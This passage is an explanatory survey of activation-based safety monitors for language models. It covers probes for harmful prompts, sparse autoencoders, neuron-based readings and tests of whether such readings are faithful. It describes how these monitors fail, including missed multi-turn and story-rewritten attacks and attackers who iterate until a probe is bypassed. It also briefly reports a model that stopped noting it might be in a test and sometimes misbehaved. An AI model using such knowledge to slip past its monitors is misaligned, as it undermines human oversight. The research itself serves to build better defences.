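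The choice of design mattered much more than the random starting point. For each design, the researchers trained probes from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation data. This typically lowered the weighted error by 0.3 percentage points, while the best design's error was almost 4 points lower than the typical linear mean probe's. But on public datasets where training and test texts were alike, the plain attention probe did about as well as anything else. The more elaborate designs seem worth using mainly when the monitor will be used on much longer texts than it was trained on.

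The selected probe performed nearly as well as the prompted language models at over 10,000 times lower cost. In Kramár and colleagues' results, one variant had a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although they write that this variant outperformed all the language models. The ranking also depends on how errors are weighted. When missed attacks counted a fifth as much, the selected probe had an error of 0.88% and Flash 1.32%, partly because researchers can adjust a probe's threshold to suit the new weighting, while the prompted model outputs only yes or no.

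Error rates also varied widely by type of prompt. The selected probe flagged 6.71% of short, harmless security questions, compared with 14.09% for Flash. But the probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash, and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, compared with 21%. Using the probe but sending the 8% of prompts it was least certain about to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

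### Learning the wording instead of the concept

Probes can fail on new data for reasons other than long prompts. If harmful and harmless training examples differ in wording, topic or source, the probe can separate them without learning anything about harm.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to distinguish malicious prompts from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but they recognised only 0% to 43% of the malicious prompts in two other collections. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the original datasets, so the task hadn't required much understanding.

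The researchers then replaced the harmful content of the prompts while keeping the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these harmless prompts as malicious. When the researchers rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy rose from 20–37% to 83–100%. The probes had learned how malicious prompts in these datasets are usually phrased. They also reacted to individual words, flagging 40–80% of a set of safe prompts such as "How to kill a Python process".

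McKenzie and colleagues prepared their training data more carefully but found similar mistakes. Their probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without the word "emergency". It could also miss prompts advocating "responsible money laundering".

Despite these failures, activations may still contain usable information about harm. The malicious and ordinary prompts that Wang and colleagues used came from different datasets, so the probes could learn to separate them by phrasing. Tsatsos used a better training set, XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is paired with "How can I kill a person?" On held-out groups of these prompts, probes for four models had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best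 text-only classifier.

The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, a benchmark by other authors. The probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default probability threshold of 0.5, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and only 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions from another dataset. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. The labels came from the benchmark's moderation process, so some of the apparent false alarms may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful.

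How much this matters depends on the traffic. If 1% of a million daily prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, these rates would produce 2,900 to 4,200 false alarms a day. A false-positive rate of 1% on the other 990,000 prompts would add 9,900. A company therefore needs to measure both rates, even though the rate for alarming prompts looks much worse.

### Better training data and its limits

The most direct remedy is to pair examples so that the unwanted cue appears equally often in both groups. For some of the tests of harmful replies, Checkervarty used each user prompt twice, once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one. A probe that recognises only the prompt's topic scores no better than chance on these pairs. Such pairs are therefore useful for both training and testing any probe that judges a model's replies.

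Pairing removes only the cues that someone thought to match. XSTest matches alarming words across its safe and unsafe prompts, yet probes trained on it still had high false-alarm rates on OR-Bench, where harmless prompts sound dangerous in other ways. Training data should include many kinds of difficult negative examples, preferably from the setting where the probe will run. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions in training, which may help explain their lower false-alarm rate on such questions. Their results can't be compared directly with Tsatsos's because the models, thresholds and test prompts differ.

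More representative training data could improve a probe considerably. When Checkervarty trained the same type of probe on examples from the test datasets themselves, it reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on unseen examples for all three concepts. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the classes, and the lower scores of the other probes came from their synthetic training data. For instruction-following, a probe trained on 590 synthetic examples written without knowledge of the test datasets had an average AUROC of only 0.71.

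Validation should include at least one dataset from a different source, with a text-only classifier tested on the same examples. If the probe and the classifier score about the same, the probe may be detecting only word counts, which the classifier can do with less compute. The threshold also needs checking on each new kind of data. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest but only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Harmful prompts in OR-Bench received lower scores overall, a shift that AUROC doesn't measure.

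None of this deals with an attacker who keeps changing a prompt until it gets past the probe. Kramár and colleagues found that their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of such attacks. More examples of known attacks may help against those attacks, but the attacker can look for a kind that the training data doesn't cover.

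## Training a sparse dictionary

Unlike every probe in the previous section, a sparse dictionary is learned without labelled examples. Its directions come from unlabelled activations and are named afterwards. The dictionary is usually learned with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small neural network trained to represent an activation with a few nonzero numbers and rebuild the activation from them.

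### Encoder, sparsity and decoder

The encoder multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix, adds an offset and sets most of the results to zero:

$$z = S(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each entry of $z$ is the value of one *feature*. A dictionary often has 8 to 32 times as many features as the activation has numbers. The decoder gives each feature a direction $d_i$ and adds up the directions of the active features:

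$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets so that $\hat h$ comes close to $h$ while few features are active. In the TopK design, $S$ keeps the $k$ largest entries, and the main loss is the squared error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$. In the JumpReLU design, $S$ removes every entry below a learned threshold, and the loss also charges for each active feature:

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of non-zero } z_i)$$

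A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the activation (1.2, 1.6), the dot products are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Keeping only the largest gives 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), a perfect reconstruction from one feature. For (1.3, 1.6), the same feature has the value 2.06, and the reconstruction is about (1.24, 1.65). A classifier that reads only the features can't recover the small difference between the activation and its reconstruction.

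Without the limit on active features, a dictionary this large could rebuild any activation from meaningless directions. Researchers hope that a text involves only a few concepts at a time, and that a dictionary limited to a few directions per activation will therefore tend to learn directions that match concepts.

The penalty controls only the average number of active features, so some features can still be active on more than 10% of tokens. These features often have no clear meaning. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed most of them by adding a penalty that grows with the square of a feature's frequency. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, but they were unsure whether the new dictionary was better overall.

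### How features get names

Researchers give a language model passages where a feature has its highest values, others from across its range, and some where it is inactive, and ask the model to describe the feature. To score the description, they ask a model to use it to estimate the feature's value in new passages, then calculate the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values.

An average score over all features can be misleading. Smith and colleagues imagine a dictionary in which most features each respond to one particular pair of words, while a few unreadable features do nearly all the reconstruction. This dictionary would score very well, so they recommend weighting each feature by how often it is active.

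The name given to a single feature can also be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone who plans to watch a feature because of its name should first test it on examples with known answers.

### One feature or a small classifier

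The simplest way to use a dictionary for detection is to pick a feature with a suitable name and raise an alarm when its value passes a threshold. This needs no training examples beyond those used to check the feature and set the threshold.

The alternative is an *SAE probe*, a classifier that reads several features. Kantamneni and colleagues choose the $k$ features whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples, that is, those with the largest

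$$\left|\bar z_i^{\,+} - \bar z_i^{\,-}\right|$$

and fit a logistic regression to them, with $k$ set to 16 or 128. An SAE probe needs labels just as an ordinary probe does. Its supposed advantage is that 16 meaningful inputs leave less room than several thousand raw numbers for fitting accidents of the training data.

### Tests on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the large evaluation that Peng and colleagues cite. Its tasks included recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They read the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, at the last token of each text, and repeated the core tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

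To avoid picking a winner after the fact, the researchers chose a method for each task as a practitioner would, by its score on validation data. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the score on test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

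SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the poor-data conditions where they should have had a better chance. The researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and corrupted up to half the labels. SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression on eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts. In one of these, a feature for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French. The feature was inactive on the French phrase, so it had captured the concept in only some languages.

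An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes that read the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues show how such a result can come from a weak comparison. When both methods read only the last token, SAE probes beat plain probes on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while the plain probes still read one token. It fell to 8.7% when the plain probes could also use attention pooling. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the same team, reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when the team tried hard to find a strong baseline.

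### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues tested a single safety task in more depth. They trained on 4,046 prompts, some harmful and some not, and tested on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the harmful test prompts used tricks for bypassing safety training that did not appear in the training prompts. Some of the harmless ones contained alarming text, but the request was only to do something like repeat it in capitals.

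A plain linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new kinds of prompts. The best single feature could not fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 features fitted it and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed about half the gap for single features. Probes trained on the reconstruction $\hat h$ also did somewhat worse than probes on $h$, which supports the explanation that dictionaries discard useful information.

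The team reduced its work on SAEs after this and similar results elsewhere. Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in the comments that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few readable concepts, and dictionaries could be good at finding concepts even if they don't. Smith and colleagues partly concede this, writing that they are no longer sure an ideal SAE should do better. But when labelled examples exist, a plain probe is still easier to build and usually at least as good a detector.

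### Detecting personal data at Rakuten

The best case for SAE probes comes from a deployed system. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of messages to its AI agents. It couldn't train a detector on its customers' personal data, so it needed one that could learn from synthetic messages and work on real ones. According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), Goodfire and Rakuten ran Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model and trained a dictionary of 32,768 features on one of its middle layers. A classifier then used the features to label each token.

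SAE probes found more of the personal data in real messages than plain or attention probes did, and their performance dropped less from synthetic to real text. Rakuten put the SAE probes into use. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, was surprised by the result and suggests several reasons. The shift to real data may have been larger than in earlier tests, the dictionary was smaller relative to the model, the task concerned single tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was Japanese. All of these differed at once, so it's unclear which one mattered. In a separate comparison on the training distribution, plain probes did better when the text was only in English.

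Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on the same synthetic data. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and beat it at finding at least half of each item. A small fine-tuned model is therefore a sensible first choice for a single, fixed detection task. The dictionary is more attractive when the list of things to detect keeps growing, because each new probe can reuse the same features.

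### Checking the features themselves

Poor detection would matter less if the features were known to be the model's real concepts, but nobody has a list of a real model's concepts to compare them with. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead made artificial data from features they had chosen. In the paper's conference version, three of four modern designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance.

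Artificial data may be harder or easier than real activations, so the 7% to 9% shouldn't be applied to a language model. The gap between the two measures does carry over, however. Developers commonly judge a dictionary by its reconstruction error, which can be acceptably low even when most of the features are wrong. Related tests on randomly initialised networks raise the same doubt about features that look interpretable.

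### Finding what nobody labelled

A dictionary's remaining advantage is that it can suggest concepts. Before their main test, Smith and colleagues looked at which features best separated their harmful and harmless prompts. One of the best responded to question marks. Questions appeared only among the harmless prompts, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They corrected the data before training any probes, so the dictionary also helped the plain probes that later outperformed it.

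Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. A feature for full stops separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. In a well-known grammar dataset, a feature for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and a vote among three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. On those mislabelled examples, the single feature was more accurate than an SAE probe or a plain probe.

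In both cases, plain probes could have revealed the problem too. The researchers ran one over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most to punctuation. But a plain probe gives one score that mixes everything it has learned, whereas an SAE probe can show several separate cues, each with a draft description. Since the flaws are in the data, anyone building a probe could check its training set with a public dictionary for a different model.

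A newer method challenges the dictionary's lead in discovery as well. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, skip training and simply store 26 million activations together with the text around them. Given a new activation, a language-model agent does the following:

1. Look up the most similar stored activations and read their texts.
2. Propose a theme that they share, and average the matching activations to get a direction for it.
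3. Remove that direction from the activation and search again, to find the next theme.

The researchers averaged the activations over each of several hundred short documents and asked the agent to name five main concepts without seeing the document. Its answers covered 1.9 times as much of the content as those from a public SAE, whose descriptions were often vague. However, the agent initially did badly on summaries of US bills because the stored texts included little law, so the researchers added legal documents. They made no similar change to the SAE. This is partly their point, because adding texts to a database is easier than retraining a dictionary. Still, the size of the advantage probably depends on how well the stored texts suit the task.

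### A dictionary learned from the unembedding matrix

All of these dictionaries depend on the text that produced the activations. Sparse Readout Prism, which He and colleagues used to compare lenses fitted on different languages, learns its features from the rows of the unembedding matrix instead. An SAE rebuilds the row $w_v$ of each token $v$ from the average row $\mu$ and at most 256 features in the main experiments, with an error $r_v$:

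$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,d_i + r_v$$

One token can then have several features. If $\tilde h$ is the vector that a lens passes to the unembedding matrix, the token's score splits exactly into parts:

$$w_v\cdot\tilde h = \mu\cdot\tilde h + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,(d_i\cdot\tilde h) + r_v\cdot\tilde h$$

Suppose the row for "bug" contains 2 units of an insect feature and 3 units of a software feature. If $\tilde h$ has a dot product of 0.5 with the first and 4 with the second, they contribute 1 and 12 to the score, so the lens gives "bug" mainly because of its software sense. In a real example, "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" 20.37 above "insect". The features accounted for 20.43 of that difference and the error for −0.06, and the largest contributions came from features about software defects.

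He and colleagues tested the method on 8,009 such differences between two tokens' scores. Depending on the model, it got the sign right and the size within 50% in 72% to 81% of cases, 9 to 17 percentage points better than the best simpler method. They also used it to tell apart the senses of 20 ambiguous words. With eight features per sense, accuracy was 90% and 92% on two Qwen models, compared with 96% and 97% for a simple classifier using the whole vector. As with ordinary SAEs, the features lose some information.

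The loss can be severe. When He and colleagues replaced the unembedding matrix of one small Gemma model with the rebuilt version, the top token stayed the same in only 33% of cases, even though the features explained most of the variance in the rows. The features also vary between training runs, so a feature's number identifies it only within one dictionary. Because the method explains a lens's scores, any errors in those scores carry over to the explanation.

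### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

A transformer already contains something very like a decoder. Inside an MLP block, each neuron computes one number $a_i$, and the block adds

$$\sum_i a_i w_i$$

to the residual stream, where $w_i$ is a fixed vector of output weights. This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, with neurons in place of features and no dictionary to train. (These neurons are the hidden units of the MLP block, not entries of the residual stream.)

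Anthropic (2023) helped popularise SAEs by arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand, since many respond to unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata attributes the old image model's jumbled last layer to its architecture, and reports that ordinary improvements made 99% to 100% of the neurons there easy to interpret without changing the model's size or training data.

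In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggest looking at what a language model's neuron adds instead of what activates it. They read its output weights through the J-lens. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. The neuron's automatic description, which is based on the texts that activate it, doesn't include the name.

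In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Both results are encouraging for reading neurons, but the first depends on the J-lens, which could presumably miss a second concept that has no single-token name.

There is also evidence that few neurons matter at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in selected parts of a Qwen model to zero, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neurons would respond to a passage. The comparison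 passages were random text, though, whereas a safety monitor has to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

The sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore have neurons that are individually easier to read and still be harder to read as a whole.

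This matters less for detection, which needs only a few good neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons for harmful text by examining what activates them and what they add, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected it better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labels. They are most useful when an operator has the model's weights and faces a new kind of misuse that nobody has yet collected examples of.

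## Testing whether a reading is faithful

Every reading method produces some result for any activation, even one that contains nothing relevant. Someone might make three claims about a result that looks good. The weakest is that the information can be decoded from the activation. A stronger one is that the model has computed the information and represents it. The strongest is that the model uses that representation to produce its output.

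Suppose a prompt gives a woman's birth year, 1980, and the current year, 2026, and an activation stores both numbers. A linear probe can subtract one from the other and output her age, 46, even if the model never computed it. If the model did compute her age, it may still not use the result when generating the next sentence. The probe is equally accurate in all these cases, so separate tests are needed to show that the model computed her age and that it used the result.

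| Claim | Test | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The information can be decoded | Train the same probe on random labels | It does almost as well |
| The model represents it | Apply the same reader to a model with random weights | It does almost as well |
| The model represents it | Give a classifier only the text | It does as well as the reader |
| The model uses it | Remove the direction or swap it for another | The output stays the same |

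### Control tasks with random labels

A flexible probe can memorise the right label for each word, using the activation only to recognise the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. They assigned every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained probes to predict these tags. ELMo had no reason to represent the random tags, so a probe could learn them only word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

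$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize such probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

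Random labels should be assigned so that a probe can still use the suspected shortcut to predict them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying in an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Copying works more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on the other, so they detect more than position.

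Low selectivity doesn't always mean that a probe is bad. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, although other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. Activations that make each word easy to identify also make random labels easier to learn.

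Control tasks can't detect the problem with the age probe. The probe can use subtraction to get the ages of people it has never seen, but it couldn't learn randomly assigned ages, so it would look highly selective.

A lens has no labels to memorise, but its users can still fool themselves by searching its output for suspicious words. A grid of 40 layers and 500 token positions has 20,000 cells. If a suspicious word has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ranking first in any given cell on harmless text, it will rank first in about 20 of them. This is another reason to check how often the word appears on harmless text.

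### The same reader on a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time, which did not correct for the number of comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar false discoveries about language models. Probes, sparse dictionaries and even methods based on interventions have produced plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

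The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on $B$ random networks with the same architecture and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained model, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so 20 networks can be enough.

This test changed the conclusions about BERT, an older language model. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers.

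Probes do well on random networks because these networks don't erase their input. Each word still has its own vector, and enough of that vector survives the random layers for a probe to learn that "wonderful" goes with positive reviews. If a probe does as well on a random network as on the trained model, its success is therefore no evidence that the model computed the information, though this doesn't mean the information is missing.

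The choice of what to randomise also matters. In a test on place names, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept the trained input vectors of Pythia-160m and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. The random layers reduced this to 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly. The trained layers seem to add something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

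Another option is to rotate the real activations at random, which takes less compute because it needs no new networks. This is a reasonable test for a lens, whose directions stay fixed when the activations are rotated, but it is useless for an ordinary linear probe retrained on the rotated activations, because the probe can learn the rotated direction.

Random networks are a particular problem for sparse dictionaries, whose main appeal is that their features look meaningful. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted dictionaries to trained and random Pythia models of many sizes. In many settings, features from the two kinds of model got about the same interpretability scores.

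Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but randomised parts of the dictionary. They either fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from random starting points. These partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for classification, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing facts.

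The version with limited movement is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but they could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to the start. Even so, these results make average interpretability scores nearly worthless as evidence that a dictionary has found the model's concepts, so anyone who wants to rely on a feature has to test it individually.

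### A baseline that sees only the text

The text-only classifiers used to check probes can also help test whether a model represents a concept. Tsatsos's probes clearly beat the best text classifier on prompts matched for alarming words. This is some evidence that the activations contained an assessment of the request that was hard to get from its words.

The baseline should use all the information available to an outside observer. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses J-lens readings to detect written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Its text-only baseline is a language model that gets the question, the reasoning and the final answer, but not the correct answer or the name of the model that wrote the reasoning. If J-lens readings did no better than this baseline, an auditor could just read the transcript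 instead.

This test does detect the problem with the age probe, because a classifier can subtract the years in the text just as easily. But a tie with the text baseline doesn't prove that the model lacks the representation.

### Removing or swapping a direction

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change an activation along it and let the later layers run. They can remove the direction by subtracting the activation's component along it. A swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts:

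$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

The columns of $V$ are the two concept directions, $c$ contains the amount of each in the activation $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ accounts for the overlap between directions that aren't at right angles. For example, if the direction for "soccer" is (1, 0, 0), the one for "rugby" is (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (5, 1, 4), then the amounts are 5 and 1. The swap gives (1, 5, 4) and doesn't change the third number.

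A successful swap is better evidence that a reading is faithful than a successful removal, because removing a direction may change the answer simply by damaging the activation. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6, which damage alone would be unlikely to cause.

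If removing a component doesn't change the output, the output may still depend on that component. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two components that both copy an input of 0 or 1, and an output that is 1 if either component is 1. Removing one component changes nothing because the other still copies the input. Setting one component to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which reveals the dependence.

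The result can also depend on where the change is made. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) asked the small open model Gemma-3-4B for facts such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The J-lens showed "Texas" both at "Dallas" and at the end of the prompt. Swapping the state or country at the city's token could redirect the answer in 92% to 98% of cases, but the model did not use the same information at the end of the prompt, a difference that the lens alone could not have revealed.

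Two controls make such results easier to interpret. One changes the activation by the same amount in a random direction. The other replaces the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new concept, which shows how much any edit at that point could achieve. For countries and their capitals, the J-lens swap worked in 73% of cases, the random change in none, and the full replacement in 99%.

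For opposites, such as "undue" and "due", the J-lens swap never worked at the strength tested, but the full copy worked 80% of the time. The swap failed because the J-lens direction was poor. Without the full copy, Zahedi and colleagues might have concluded instead that the model didn't use the word at that position. Words with many senses tended to rank lower in the lens, perhaps because averaging over many texts keeps only what a word does consistently.

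### Why a good detector may have little effect

The best direction for detecting a concept can be a bad one for changing it. In the two-number example from the section on probes, the corrected direction was (2, −1), although the class averages differed only in the first number. Moving an activation along that direction would also lower the second number, which is unrelated to the concept.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found this problem with real probes when they studied 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At a typical activation, the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand accounted for most of the effect on the output, and these directions changed with the context. Ordinary probes often missed them. Restricting probes to the directions with large effects made them 17% to 118% better at steering, depending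 on the model, and only 3% less accurate at detection.

Many directions can detect a concept almost equally well, but only some of them affect the output. Pushing activations along the same direction could also promote a concept in one text and suppress it in another, so a single failed push is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

The best lens also depends on the purpose of the intervention. Zahedi and colleagues could make the model output a chosen word at least 90% of the time by adding that word's logit-lens direction at the last token, starting from layers 6 to 8, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, considers the logit lens largely unsuitable for interventions. The J-lens direction achieved this only from layers 22 to 30, but it was much better for changing a fact that the model reasons from. Making the model output a chosen word is easy and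 reveals little about how the model reached its own answer.

### Anthropic's swap experiment

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes the most detailed use of swaps. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether J-lens directions have a special role or whether any direction that encodes a concept would work equally well.

The *J-space* is the set of vectors that can be written as a sum of a few J-lens directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. The limit is necessary because the vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions. Without it, J-lens directions might rebuild nearly any activation.

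The experiment worked as follows:

1. Prompt Sonnet 4.5 with "Tell me about" and a concept, and record the activation just before the reply. Subtract the average for 100 other concepts. This gives a concept vector that doesn't depend on the J-lens.
2. Find the 16 J-lens directions that best rebuild this vector. Their weighted sum is its J-space part, and whatever is left over is the remainder.
3. Ask the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it in one word.
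4. Swap the item it chose for another one that was not among its ten likeliest answers. Use the pure J-lens directions, the J-space parts or the remainders, and make all the changes the same size.
5. Count how often the new item reaches the model's top five outputs.

The J-space part of a concept vector accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping along it succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping along the rest of the vector succeeded in 5% of trials, and swapping along the pure J-lens directions succeeded in 88%.

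Making the changes equal in size favours the J-space part. Variance depends on squared length, so a part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length. The adjustment therefore enlarges it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder, so the result doesn't mean that the J-space part normally has twelve times the effect of the remainder.

A further control addresses much of this concern. When the researchers swapped the remainders again but held the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values, the success rate fell to zero. The remainders' small effect in the earlier swap seems to have arisen because later layers used them to restore the concept to the J-space.

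This is strong evidence that J-lens directions drive the model's answers when it is prompted to name what it is thinking of. The result is partly expected, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on output words. A better test is whether the directions affect the model's reasoning about a concept that never appears in its output.

The researchers built mean-difference probes for the unspoken middle step of two-step questions, again without using the J-lens. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space parts of these probes produced the answer for the new concept 61% of the time, about as often as swapping pure J-lens directions (60%). Swapping the remainders did so 28% of the time, but only 6% when the J-lens amounts were held fixed.

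Swapping the middle step ("spider") took effect earlier than swapping the answer ("8"), by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model first works out the animal and then the number of legs. It also makes it less likely that the direction for "spider" contains a little of "8" and that swapping it changes the answer directly.

In a test where the model had to use a country, month, animal or number in different ways, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Failures were concentrated among concepts that were already weak in the lens, especially number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the J-lens doesn't match well.

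Results from longer, freely written answers are less clear. In one safety test, Gurnee and colleagues removed Sonnet 4.5's directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model then rarely mentioned that it might be in a test, and it sometimes misbehaved. Nanda, in the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, notes that the removal may just stop the model from writing these words, and that what it writes affects what it does next. Nanda still expects some real effect, but the change in what the model writes makes that effect difficult to measure.

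### What the lens can't show

The same work gives the best evidence that a J-lens doesn't show everything a safety team needs. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue passages whose lines were all about the same length. The model broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have tracked their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap that should have changed lengths in the forties to the sixties had no effect on the line breaks.

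When the researchers asked for the length of a line in one such passage, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46". The same swap changed its answer to "65". The model evidently had the information in both cases, but it used the J-space only when it had to report the number or reason about it. Similarly, the model continued a story correctly in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place.

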